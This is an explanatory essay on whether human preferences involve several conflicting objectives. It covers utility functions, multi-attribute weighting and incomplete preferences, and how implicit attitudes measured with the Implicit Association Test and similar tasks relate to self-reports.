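# Whether human preferences have several objectives, and how implicit and explicit attitudes conflict

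## What it means for a preference to have several objectives

Researchers can measure how a person evaluates something by asking the person, timing their quick reactions to it, or watching what they choose. The results often disagree. This could mean that the person has several conflicting objectives, or that they have one preference and the methods measure it badly.

Suppose a man who has recently decided to eat less meat tells anyone who asks that he likes lentil stew more than burgers. On a timed sorting task, he responds faster when pleasant words share a response key with pictures of burgers than when they share one with pictures of stew. At lunch, he chooses the stew when he is with colleagues and the burger when he is alone.

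An *attitude* is a person's evaluation of something as good or bad, to some degree. *Toward an Integrative Framework for Studying Human Evaluation* (Ledgerwood, Eastwick and Smith, 2018) reports a similar definition as one of the most common in social psychology. The man's *explicit attitude* is what he tells people. Researchers infer his *implicit attitude* from his sorting times on an *indirect measure*, a task that never asks for his evaluation. The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Calling an attitude "implicit" doesn't assume that he is unaware of it, and he may know that burgers appeal to him.

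A *preference* compares two things, whereas "good" applies to one (*Preferences*, 2006, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The same entry distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. An *objective* is a respect in which a partial preference ranks options. The man may rank the two lunches one way for taste and the other way for the sake of animals, and it is an open question how, or whether, these partial rankings become a total one.

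Some apparent conflicts arise only because two questions concern different things. Ledgerwood and colleagues distinguish attitudes toward objects (this burger) from attitudes toward attributes (healthiness in food). They also distinguish how much people say they like an attribute from how strongly it predicts their liking for actual objects. Someone can sincerely say they like sweet desserts even though sweetness hardly predicts which desserts they enjoy, and this gap can be explained without a second objective.

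### From a ranking to a single number

Economists usually model a person by a ranking of options and leave the strength of feeling out. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe the ranking as the answers to an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person ticks one of three boxes: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I regard them as equally desirable. They then impose two conditions:

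- *Completeness*: for any x and y, the person finds x at least as desirable as y, or y at least as desirable as x, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if the person finds x at least as desirable as y, and y at least as desirable as z, then the person finds x at least as desirable as z.

If a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, one number per option is enough to record it. At least one option must be no more desirable than any other. We give that option, and any that tie with it, the number 1. We then give 2 to the least desirable of the remaining options, including ties, and continue until every option has a number. One option then has a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. Economists call this assignment a *utility function*, and each option's number is its *scalar utility*.

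The proof needs preferences to be both transitive and complete. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has no bottom option among the three, so the procedure cannot start. It also cannot start for someone who neither prefers one of x and y nor is indifferent between them. Dean (2015) notes in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that with infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function, but this matters little for choices between lunches.

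The numbers in a utility function represent only the order of a person's preferences, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 50, 51 without changing what they mean. A person can have a utility function in this sense without calculating anything or feeling a single kind of pleasure in varying amounts.

### Why caring about two things is not enough

Most real options are good in some respects and bad in others, and the standard model for this case is a weighted sum. Suppose a tenant judges flats on monthly rent and on the commute:

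U = w1·u1 + w2·u2

u1 is the flat's score for rent, u2 is its score for the commute, and w1 and w2 are their weights. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the usual scaling, in which the best level of each attribute scores 1, the worst scores 0, and the weights add up to 1. In this example, rents run from £900 to £1,500, commutes run from 10 to 60 minutes, and scores fall linearly as rent or commute time rises. The tenant's weights are 0.6 for rent and 0.4 for the commute.

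| Flat | Rent | u1 | Commute | u2 | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £1,050 | 0.75 | 50 min | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| B | £1,350 | 0.25 | 15 min | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The tenant narrowly prefers flat A. The weights imply an exchange rate between rent and commuting time. A pound of rent is worth 0.001 (0.6 spread over £600) and a minute of commuting is worth 0.008 (0.4 spread over 50 minutes), so the tenant would pay up to £8 a month to save a minute. Flat B saves 35 minutes, worth £280 a month, but costs £300 more.

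The weights depend on the range of flats as well as on the tenant. If the most expensive flat cost £2,100 instead of £1,500, the same trade-off of £8 per minute would require weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A researcher looking only at the weights might conclude that the tenant had started to care more about money.

A weighted sum also requires what Smith and Dyer call mutual preferential independence, which means that the rate at which a person trades some attributes against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. This is enough for three or more attributes, but two need a further condition. Mutual preferential independence could fail if a tenant who has a spare room to work in stops minding a long commute. The tenant may still have a complete and transitive ranking, and so a scalar utility, but that utility won't be a weighted sum of separate scores.

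Smith and Dyer also describe a case in which an analyst's question misrepresents a coherent preference. Their imaginary decision maker values a life as its quality times the square root of its length times a function of consumption. The analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, and the natural answer is 0.6. For a weighted sum, the correct answer is about 0.45, because the question has to be about how many years of life she would give up for each half of the improvement. If the analyst adds up the natural answers, the resulting function can rank lives in the wrong order, even though the decision maker's own ranking never changed.

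A single number per option can represent a person's preferences even if she refuses to trade one objective for another. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema-goer who always wants to sit as far back as possible and uses the distance to the left-hand exit only to break ties. No advantage in distance to the exit makes up for sitting further forward, but the numbers 1 to 2,000 can still represent her ranking of all 2,000 seats. *The heterogeneity of human value types* (2022), a forum post about aligning AI systems with human values, argues that a single utility function obscures differences between kinds of value, since people treat religious commandments as ruling out trade-offs and film choices as allowing them. This is plausible as psychology, but a person who would not eat pork at any price can still have a complete ranking, with every option that includes pork at the bottom.

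The trouble starts with other ways of combining the same ingredients. Suppose the tenant adds daylight as a third criterion and prefers one flat to another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. Any two flats that win on different criteria then have no ranking, so completeness fails. Or suppose the tenant goes by the majority of criteria, and three flats P, Q and R line up as follows:

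- Rent: P, then Q, then R
- Commute: Q, then R, then P
- Daylight: R, then P, then Q

P beats Q on rent and daylight, Q beats R on rent and commute, and R beats P on commute and daylight. The tenant's preferences now form a cycle, so they are not transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein use both rules to show that criteria that each rank the options consistently can combine into an inconsistent preference.

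A preference has several objectives in the strong sense only when giving each option a single number cannot reproduce the person's comparisons. Caring about both rent and daylight, or both taste and animals, is not enough by itself.

### Three views

On the *fixed-weight view*, people are like the tenant in the first example. They care about many attributes but trade them off at stable rates, so a single utility is enough to describe their preferences. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that most models of choice in economics, psychology and neuroscience assume some version of this view, that value has a common currency, and they think the assumption is false.

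On the *context-dependent view*, a person combines several evaluations anew at each decision and weights them according to the situation. *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) reviews evidence that the appeal of one option relative to another often depends on whether a third is available, and that an option's share of choices can even rise when more options are added. Walasek and Brown point out that such shifts are hard to explain if people value attributes in a common currency, because that would fix the trade-off between attributes.

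A defender of fixed weights can reply that the situation changed the options themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna, a polite guest, declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. She probably has a stable dislike of taking the last piece of fruit, which would explain why the orange seems to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing. A single utility function can represent this dislike if "the last apple" and "an apple" count as different outcomes. Perhaps a burger eaten alone and a burger eaten in front of colleagues are different outcomes in the same way. The reply is good when there is independent reason to think the person cares about the difference, but someone who gives it after every reversal is no longer making predictions.

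On the *incomplete view*, people never fully combine some of their objectives, so some pairs of options have no ranking. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to training software agents from human comparisons. The usual method assumes that a human judge always either prefers one option or is indifferent, and practitioners commonly discard pairs that the judge will not decide between. Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" as a fourth answer and give each option a separate utility for each objective. In the idealised case, the judge has a clear preference only when one option is better on every objective.

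An answer of "I can't say" does not always support the incomplete view, because the person may have a ranking they have not yet worked out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate kind of incompleteness from conflicts that no reflection would resolve. The lack of a unit of measurement is not enough to support the view either. *Incommensurable Values*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person can correctly judge one thing better than another with no way to measure how much better.

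Walasek and Brown's view falls somewhere between the last two. They imagine a university choosing between a researcher with an h-index (a citation score) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and another with an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The university would easily choose the first if only research mattered and the second if only teaching mattered, so its preference can reverse when its purpose changes without being irrational. If both matter at once, they hold that there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

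The views lead to different expectations about what researchers should observe.

| View | Choices | Reports | Indirect measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-weight | Fit one ranking apart from random slips, mostly between near-equal options | Imply much the same trade-offs however the question is put | Differ from reports through error, or because the task picks up one attribute and misses the total |
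| Context-dependent | Reverse predictably when the setting or the set of options changes | Shift with the setting and the wording | Shift with the setting, and forecast choices better in some settings than in others |
| Incomplete | For some pairs, people delay or pick arbitrarily, and a small bonus to one option does not settle the matter | Include "I cannot compare them" as distinct from "they are equal" | Can stay opposed to reports even after correction for error |

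The last column distinguishes the views least well, since all three allow an indirect measure to disagree with a report. The small bonus distinguishes them better. If the tenant finds two flats exactly equal, £5 off the rent of one should decide the choice, but it may change nothing if the flats are incomparable.

### Disagreeing measures and inconsistent choices

A man may say he prefers stew to a burger while his times on a sorting task favour the burger. This conflict between two measures is a different kind of evidence from a set of choices that fits no single ranking, and neither implies the other. He could choose the stew every day, consistent with a single utility function, while his sorting times still favoured the burger. Another person's reports and sorting times could agree, even though they chose flat A over B, B over C, and C over A.

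When measures disagree, part of the gap may be *method variance*, meaning differences between people's scores that come from the kind of task rather than from what researchers want the task to measure.

Inconsistent choices bear more directly on whether one number per option is enough to describe a person's preferences. Dean's minimal example is a person who chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. No complete and transitive ranking fits all three choices. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, 36 questions in all, and only 15% of about 1,300 sets of answers had no violations of transitivity. Nine packages form 84 sets of three, and the median respondent's answers violated transitivity in 6 of them.

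Inconsistent choices are weaker evidence for several objectives than they look. A quarter of the respondents were inconsistent when comparing three packages, two of which were the same weekend in Paris with the hotel, food and price listed in a different order. Almost all respondents said they were indifferent between the two descriptions, but the order affected how each compared with the third package. Since nobody has a separate objective about the order of a list, several objectives can't explain this effect. Dean also cautions that a choice shows a preference only if people pick the best available option. A customer who buys one bottle from a large wine shop has probably not looked at all the others, so the bottle they bought may not be the one they would like best.

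Studies of measures that disagree mostly report correlations. A *correlation coefficient*, r, is a number from −1 to +1 that describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is +1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising line, −1 when they fall exactly on a falling line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that can be predicted from the other using a straight line, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

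A correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes across people does not show whether the two conflict in any one person. Suppose zero is neutral on both a questionnaire and an indirect measure, and everyone scores exactly one point lower on the indirect measure. The correlation would be a perfect +1, but everyone who scored between 0 and 1 on the questionnaire would have a positive explicit attitude and a negative implicit one.

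## How implicit and explicit attitudes are measured

A questionnaire and a sorting task each produce a number for a person's attitude. A zero on the questionnaire usually means that the person ticked "neutral", while a zero on the sorting task means that they were equally fast under two sets of instructions. A gap between the two numbers is worth explaining only if both are reasonably free of noise and concern the same thing.

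### Asking directly

In a direct measure, people report their own evaluation, for example by choosing a point on a rating scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". A *feeling thermometer* is a rating scale for how warmly someone feels towards a thing or a group. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) asked five questions about each pair of social groups. Participants indicated which group they preferred on a scale from −3 to +3, and rated each group on a seven-point thermometer and on a slider from −100 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the groups on the thermometers and on the sliders, put both differences and the preference rating on a common scale, and averaged the three.

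People can change their answers to look good. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Kurdi and Banaji (2022) say this concern is part of why psychologists became interested in indirect measures. Around the middle of the twentieth century, people began to report fewer openly negative attitudes about race and gender, and psychologists began to doubt self-reports on topics where one answer is socially expected.

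The wording of a question also affects the attitudes people report, even when they have nothing to hide. *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* (Gawronski, 2019) reanalysed a study in which people rated the categories "Black people" and "White people" on a feeling thermometer and rated how likeable individual Black and White faces were. Racial bias on one set of ratings was almost unrelated to bias on the other (r = .07). Both measures were direct, so implicit attitudes don't explain the weak correlation.

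People also have limited knowledge of themselves. Gawronski thinks they usually know how much they like something but often don't know why. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit? What Do You Mean?*, give the example of weather, which can change people's mood and so affect how satisfied they say they are with their lives, without their noticing the influence. Such an answer is sincere, but the person would probably want to leave out the weather's effect.

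### The Implicit Association Test

In an IAT, words and pictures appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, and the person sorts each with a left or a right key. Suppose the man who is trying to eat less meat takes one with pictures of burgers and lentil stew. Regaço, Harte and colleagues (2025), in *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences*, describe the usual seven blocks, which for him would be:

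| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | Burgers | Stew |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Burgers or pleasant words | Stew or unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | Burgers or pleasant words | Stew or unpleasant words |
| 5 | More than 20 | Stew | Burgers |
| 6 | 20 | Stew or pleasant words | Burgers or unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Stew or pleasant words | Burgers or unpleasant words |

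In the combined blocks (3, 4, 6 and 7), pictures and words alternate. If he likes burgers more than stew, he should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, because burgers then share a key with other things he finds pleasant. Half of the participants usually get the two pairings in the opposite order, so that practice doesn't favour one pairing across the whole group.

The score, called D, uses only the combined blocks. It is the difference in mean response time between the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the trials:

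D = (mean for burgers with unpleasant − mean for burgers with pleasant) / standard deviation of all the trials

If the man averages 700 milliseconds (ms) when burgers share a key with pleasant words and 850 ms when they share one with unpleasant words, and the standard deviation is 300 ms, then D is 150/300 = 0.5 in favour of burgers. The standard method calculates D once for the short blocks (3 and 6) and once for the long ones (4 and 7), then averages the two. If the short blocks gave him 0.5 and the long ones 0.4, his final score would be 0.45.

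Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow people from getting extreme scores just because they are slow. Someone who took twice as long as the man on every trial would have a gap of 300 ms and a standard deviation of 600 ms, and so the same D. The division also limits D to about 2 in either direction, because a bigger gap between the pairings also increases the standard deviation across all the trials. Across ten IATs about social groups, Axt and colleagues found average scores between 0.04 and 0.62, and people typically differed from the average by about 0.4.

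When someone presses the wrong key, a red X appears. The preferred scoring method keeps the clock running until they press the correct key. The alternative is to add a penalty, often 600 ms, so an error made at 650 ms is scored as 1,250 ms. Researchers drop trials longer than 10 seconds and exclude anyone with more than 10% of their trials faster than 300 ms. According to *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021), people that fast are pressing keys as quickly as they can and get about half of them wrong. The paper advises keeping people with error rates of nearly 40%, as long as they are really trying.

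Things other than attitudes also affect the score. If the man had trouble recognising pictures of lentil stew, he would sort them slowly, and the IAT could make it look as if he dislikes stew. This is why Greenwald and colleagues recommend using only familiar categories and easily sorted pictures. They also note that people's first IAT tends to give a more extreme score than later ones, so a less extreme score after a treatment may not be due to the treatment. Santos, Do Bú and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit association tests for all*, list further influences, including how well a person can switch between mental tasks and whether they take the test in public or in private. People can also fake their results, at least when researchers tell them to.

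### Three other indirect measures

The *single-category IAT* removes the comparison food. The man sorts burgers, pleasant words and unpleasant words. Burgers share a key with pleasant words in some blocks and with unpleasant words in others. Axt and colleagues used a version with four scored blocks of 48 trials. In each block, 14 trials show the category, 14 show the words that share its key, and 20 show the other words. Researchers again divide the difference in response times between the two pairings by the standard deviation.

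In *evaluative priming*, the man only has to sort words as good or bad, but a picture flashes up for 200 ms before each word. If burgers appeal to him, a picture of one should help him with good words and slow him down on bad ones. For burgers, researchers take his mean time on bad words minus his mean time on good words and divide by the standard deviation. They do the same for stew and subtract one result from the other. If he takes 650 ms for bad words and 620 ms for good ones after a burger, takes 640 ms for both after stew, and has a standard deviation of 150 ms throughout, he scores 0.2 for burgers, 0 for stew and 0.2 overall. (Axt and colleagues first take logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very slow trials.)

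The *affect misattribution procedure* uses the man's judgements rather than his speed. He briefly sees a picture of a burger or of stew, followed by a symbol that means nothing to him, usually a Chinese character. He is told to ignore the picture and judge whether the symbol is more or less pleasant than average. He is expected to mistake some of his reaction to the food for a reaction to the symbol. If he calls 60% of the symbols that follow burgers pleasant, and 45% of those that follow stew, his score is 15 percentage points in favour of burgers.

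### What a relative score leaves out

An IAT score of 0.45 in favour of burgers doesn't show that the man likes burgers. He might like both foods but prefer burgers, or dislike both but dislike stew more. If the score rose after he watched a film about farming, he might have come to like burgers more or stew less.

In a study by Axt and colleagues, a race IAT gave an average score of 0.35 in favour of White people over Black people. Other volunteers from the same pool took a single-category IAT about Black people only, and on average they associated Black people more with good words than with bad ones. These results are compatible, since people could have positive associations with both groups and stronger ones with White people. The race IAT score alone therefore does not show that people had negative associations with Black people.

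A score of zero on the single-category test is hard to interpret. Even for the ordinary IAT, researchers disagree about whether equal speed means no preference. Greenwald and colleagues describe an argument by Blanton and others that the true neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation above zero. If so, the test overstates the share of people with an implicit preference for White people by about 30%.

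The reply that Greenwald and colleagues find most convincing uses sets of three related IATs, which might measure how strongly people associate themselves with women, women with good things, and themselves with good things. If a group identifies strongly with women, those who like women more should also like themselves more. If the group on average identifies no more with women than with men, liking for women and liking for oneself should be uncorrelated. More generally, the correlation between any two of the tests should be zero when the average score on the third is zero. Across 36 studies with 9,808 respondents, the fitted line reached zero correlation at an average score only 0.005 from zero, in units of D. This is good evidence that the IAT's zero is about right on average, provided the theory behind the prediction is correct. It is much weaker evidence about any single IAT, where one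 category may be less familiar than the other.

Claims of *dissociation* depend on the zero point when they mean that someone's implicit and explicit attitudes point in opposite directions. If the neutral point on the food IAT were 0.5, the man's score of 0.45 would indicate a very slight preference for stew, consistent with what he says.

### Reliability

The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random noise. *Internal consistency* is how well different parts of one session, such as two halves of the trials, agree with each other. Researchers often report it as alpha. *Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions.

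Greenwald and colleagues report that the IAT has an average alpha of .80 across 257 studies and an average test-retest correlation of .50 across 58 studies. These figures imply that about half of the variation in a single session's scores is stable over time, another 30% is consistent within that session but doesn't carry over to others, and 20% is noise.

With a spread of 0.4 between people and a test-retest reliability of .50, a typical score lies about 0.3 away from the person's own long-run average. The man's 0.45 on a single day could easily come from someone whose average is close to zero. Greenwald and colleagues therefore advise against using one IAT to diagnose anybody, and compare it to blood pressure, which doctors measure several times. The average of k repetitions of a test with reliability r has an expected reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging eight IATs with r = .50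 should therefore give a reliability of .89, which matches the result of a study that averaged eight IATs taken by each person over two years.

The 30% that is systematic but temporary is more relevant to whether people have several objectives. Retest correlations at the longest intervals are about as high as those within two days, which suggests that people's attitudes fluctuate around a fairly steady level from session to session rather than drifting slowly. On the context-dependent view, these fluctuations could occur because different situations bring out different evaluations. Gawronski cites a study in which an ordinary IAT had a retest correlation of .29 over two weeks, compared with .72 for a version with background pictures that gave the faces a consistent setting. That supports the context-dependent view, but it is one study, and alertness or a change of strategy could also make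 a session unusual.

In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) tried to separate the accuracy of people's responses on the race Implicit Association Test from their evaluative associations. They used six datasets with 2,036 people, each tested twice. Accuracy was fairly stable, but the associations were measured with only modest reliability and had poor stability. They conclude that the associations either depend on context or are stable but noisily measured, and they can't tell which from their data.

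The other tasks vary a lot in internal consistency. The figures for the first three tasks below are ranges over the ten topics that Axt and colleagues tested. The last figure is from *Development and initial validation of the implicit internalized sexual orientation stigma affect misattribution procedure*, which describes a single version of that task.

| Task | What the person does | What researchers record | Alpha |
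| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAT | Sorts two categories and two kinds of word | Response times | .73 to .85 |
| Single-category IAT | Sorts one category and two kinds of word | Response times | .62 to .76 |
| Evaluative priming | Sorts words after seeing a picture | Response times | .24 to .55 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | Judges a symbol after seeing a picture | Judgements | .74 to .85 |

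Evaluative priming has low reliability, probably in part because people don't have to respond to the picture, which makes the effect small, and because the score is a difference between two differences, each with its own noise. A task's reliability also varies between studies. Two single-category IATs in *In the I of the beholder*, a study of psychopathy, had reliabilities of .79 and .86. The affect misattribution procedure had retest reliabilities between .46 and .67 in the same validation study, similar to the IAT's. Retest figures are rare because few researchers give the same people the same task twice.

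Explicit measures are usually more stable than implicit ones. In two studies by Gawronski and others on race, politics and self-concept, retest correlations over one to two months averaged .75 for explicit measures and .54 for implicit ones. But explicit measures are not always reliable. In *Measuring gender attitudes*, a study of adolescents in India, two IATs had alphas of .72 and .61. The full questionnaire had an alpha of .72, but its subscale on attitudes to fertility had an alpha of only .04, meaning that the answers to its questions were almost unrelated to each other.

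### How well the tasks agree

People who score high on one indirect measure often don't score high on others, which suggests that the measures don't all pick up the same implicit attitude. Axt and colleagues describe a study in which 84 people took six measures meant to capture automatic self-esteem, and no two correlated above .23. A comparison of seven tasks with over 20,000 participants found low correlations for self-esteem, moderate ones for race and high ones for politics. The correlations therefore depend on the topic as well as the task, perhaps because people's political evaluations are more clear-cut than their evaluations of themselves.

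Agreement may be low partly because the tasks use different pictures, time limits and numbers of trials. Laukenmann and Calanchini removed these differences in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures*. They gave 372 students three tasks about the stereotype that Black men are dangerous, all with the same faces, the same drawings of guns and tools, and a 700 ms limit. In one, students saw a face and then identified an object as a gun or a tool. In another, they chose "shoot" or "don't shoot" when a face appeared next to an object. The third was an IAT. Bias in error rates correlated at .18 between the two weapon tasks, but their correlations with the IAT were only .06 and .02. For bias in response times, the corresponding correlations were .15, .02 and .01.

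Laukenmann and Calanchini then used a model that separates control from bias. In the model, a person identifies the object correctly with probability C. Otherwise, they answer "gun" with probability A, which can depend on the face. The chance of mistaking a tool for a gun is (1 − C) × A. On the task where the face came before the object, C was about .75, and A was .54 after a Black face and .46 after a White one. This gives error rates of 13.5% and 11.5%, or one extra mistake for every 50 tools shown after a Black face. A difference that small is hard to detect in each person, so it isn't surprising that simple scores are noisy.

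The model only partly improved agreement between the tasks. Its estimates of bias correlated at .38 between the two weapon tasks and at .16 and .11 with the IAT, while its estimates of control correlated at .52 to .65. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, which is a clear case of method variance. People with a strong bias on one task often had little on another. Correcting for measurement error can raise the correlations between tasks, though critics dispute the assumptions behind such corrections.

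Disagreement between indirect measures is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a second objective from one of them. If the man's IAT favours burgers and his evaluative priming score favours stew, either he has more than two attitudes towards these foods or at least one of the tasks mostly measures something other than his attitudes.

### What "implicit" means

Psychologists use "implicit" to mean several things. When Greenwald and Banaji introduced implicit attitudes in 1995, they defined them as traces of past experience that people can't identify accurately by introspection, which suggests that they are unconscious. Most of the evidence since then goes against this. Gawronski describes experiments in which people predicted their results on several IATs about social groups before taking them. Their predictions correlated with their scores at about .65, even though their ordinary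 ratings of the groups correlated only weakly with their scores, as is usual. People may still be unaware of where an implicit attitude came from, but this is often true of explicit attitudes too.

Corneille and Hütter distinguish three main meanings in the research literature and find fault with all of them:

- *Indirect*: researchers inferred the attitude without asking for it. This says nothing about what happens in the mind, but people easily slip into treating it as if it did. Greenwald and Banaji have admitted to such lapses themselves.
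- *Automatic*: the evaluation is unintended, effortless, uncontrollable or unconscious. These features can come apart. The man's reaction to a burger could be unintended and yet perfectly conscious. And every measure is partly automatic, including an unhurried questionnaire on which the weather affects the answers.
- *Associative*: the evaluation comes from links between concepts in memory. Simple links can't represent much of what people know. Links between "Mary", "Paul" and "love", for example, don't specify who loves whom. IAT scores also reflect things other than associations.

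Corneille and Hütter want researchers to replace the word "implicit" with "indirect" or "automatic", and to specify which feature of automaticity they mean when they use "automatic".

Greenwald and colleagues, writing a year later, keep "implicit" and use it to mean indirectly measured. They defend this on practical grounds, arguing that researchers can readily agree on whether a measure is indirect but find it much harder to agree on how automatic it is. This is mostly right, although there are borderline cases such as the Modern Racism Scale, which asks people whether they agree, for example, that discrimination is no longer a problem. Machery (2021) contrasts the scale with indirect measures because it asks about the objects of people's attitudes, whereas Corneille and Hütter consider it ambiguous. Laukenmann and Calanchini avoid the issue by calling their tasks "indirect" rather than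 "implicit".

The indirect meaning is the safest of the three because it assumes the least. Calling the man's attitude to burgers "implicit" in this sense isn't evidence that he has a second evaluation competing with the one he reports.

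## How far implicit and explicit attitudes disagree

People who show a stronger preference on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) also tend to report a stronger one, but the correlation is usually weak. *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the Implicit Association Test* (Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues, 2005) pooled 126 studies and found a mean correlation of .24. In *Moderators of the Relationship Between Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, Nosek (2005) had volunteers on a public website take an IAT and rate their warmth towards both items in one of 57 pairs, such as Coke and Pepsi or gun rights and gun control. Across 11,501 usable sessions, the average correlation was .36, and it was significantly positive for 52 of the pairs.

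The two averages are further apart than they look. *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?* (2005), a review by Nosek and three members of the same group, including Hofmann and Gschwendner, describes the .24 as a "corrected" correlation, which in a meta-analysis normally means it already allows for unreliable measures. Nosek's .36 is a raw figure. The review suggests two reasons for the difference. First, many of the pooled studies used questionnaires that didn't closely match the IAT, whereas Nosek's warmth ratings concerned the same two things as the test. Second, laboratory researchers tend to choose topics where they expect people's implicit and explicit attitudes to differ.

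The correlation also varies a lot between topics. In data from the 2000 US presidential election, it was .86 for George Bush against Al Gore. Nosek found a correlation of .66 for the same pair in 2003, more than two years after the election. The correlation was only .12 for the future and the past, .10 for thin and fat people, and −.05 for women and men. Nosek thinks the last figure is so low because some volunteers took the warmth question to be about general liking and others about sexual attraction.

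### Low correlations and conflicts

A correlation can't show whether two attitudes conflict, so the table gives the averages for five of Nosek's pairs. A positive number favours the first item in each pair, and the difference in warmth could range from −8 to +8.

| Pair | Average IAT score | Average difference in reported warmth | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro-choice / pro-life | 0.20 | 1.91 | .70 |
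| Creationism / evolution | 0.25 | −1.49 | .60 |
| Vegetables / meat | 0.41 | 0.36 | .46 |
| Rich people / poor people | 1.00 | −0.44 | .16 |
| Future / past | 0.85 | 1.07 | .12 |

Volunteers who leaned furthest towards creationism over evolution on the IAT also tended to report the most warmth towards creationism. But the average volunteer favoured creationism on the IAT and evolution in their warmth ratings. For the future and the past, the correlation between IAT scores and ratings was close to zero, even though the average volunteer preferred the future on both.

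In nine of the 57 pairs, the average implicit and explicit preferences both differed significantly from zero and pointed in opposite directions. The clearest case is rich and poor people. IAT scores for this pair averaged 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so if they followed a bell curve, about 99% of volunteers scored above zero, which indicates an implicit preference for rich people. Almost anyone who reported feeling warmer towards poor people therefore had a dissociation. This assumes that zero on this IAT is neutral, which it may not be, since words to do with wealth could be easier to sort with pleasant words whatever people think of the rich.

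### When the two measures agree

Nosek also asked the volunteers about four features of their attitudes that might affect how well the two measures agree. Each had a small effect, even when he tested all four together (d between 0.15 and 0.24, where psychologists usually call 0.2 small).

The first was *self-presentation*, or how much people adjust their answers to look good to others or to themselves. Agreement was weaker among volunteers who said, for example, that they tried to hide negative thoughts about the thing in question, as we would expect if some people edit their answers. But on its own, self-presentation made almost no difference (d = 0.06). Volunteers who were more concerned about appearances also tended to have stronger attitudes, which go with better agreement, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

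*Strength* meant how important and familiar an attitude was, and how often the person had thought about it. Judging a thing many times may make the judgment automatic, or an evaluation that comes to mind easily may shape what the person reports. If either is right, a gap between someone's implicit and explicit attitudes on a topic they rarely think about may only mean that they have no settled evaluation for the tests to measure.

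*Dimensionality* was the extent to which liking one thing implies disliking the other. Most people who favour gun control oppose gun rights, but liking men doesn't imply disliking women. Implicit and explicit attitudes agreed more closely for pairs of opposites. Nosek notes that this could be specific to measures that compare two things, as the IAT does. If so, some of the gap on other topics comes from forcing a comparison people don't naturally make.

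*Distinctiveness* was how far volunteers thought their own evaluation differed from the average person's. Implicit and explicit attitudes agreed more closely in those who thought they were unusual. Nosek's explanation is that people need some idea of what others feel to place themselves on a scale. A person who rates ice cream 5 out of 6 is partly guessing how much everyone else likes it, and a bad guess widens the gap between the two measures even if they know exactly how they feel.

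The result for distinctiveness is also evidence against the idea that the IAT measures the views common in a person's culture rather than the person's own. If that idea were right, IAT scores and reported preferences should agree least among people who disagree with their culture. Nosek found that volunteers' estimates of the average person's preferences were unrelated to their IAT scores after he controlled for their own reported preferences.

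Together, the four features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between topics in how closely the measures were related. This suggests that agreement differs between politics and body weight mainly because people relate to the two topics differently. But Nosek didn't manipulate these features, so his study can't show that they cause agreement. The meta-analysis attributes about half of the variability in its correlations to such factors. It points more towards the questions themselves, since correlations were higher when people reported their attitudes more spontaneously and when the two measures were about the same thing.

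### Correcting for measurement error

Random error in either measure makes a correlation smaller, which statisticians call *attenuation*. If the errors are independent, the expected correlation is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

We can estimate the correlation between error-free scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose an IAT with a reliability of .50 correlates at .30 with a questionnaire whose reliability is .80. The square root of .50 × .80 is .63, and .30 / .63 is about .47. The share of variation in one score that we can predict from the other rises from 9% to 22%.

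The corrected correlation depends on which reliability we use. The .50 is the IAT's typical test-retest correlation, so this calculation treats everything that changes between sessions as error. If we use the typical internal consistency of .80 instead, the corrected correlation is only .38. If some of the change between sessions is real, as the context-dependent view allows, a correction based on .50 is too large.

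By the same formula, an IAT with a reliability of .80 can't be expected to correlate above .89 even with a perfect questionnaire, so the .86 for Bush and Gore leaves almost no disagreement to explain.

Correcting for error affects correlations more than it affects conflicts. Random errors cancel out when we average over two hundred people, so they can't explain why the average volunteer favoured creationism on one measure and evolution on the other. However, one person's score can easily fall on the wrong side of zero because of random error.

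### One attitude and two methods

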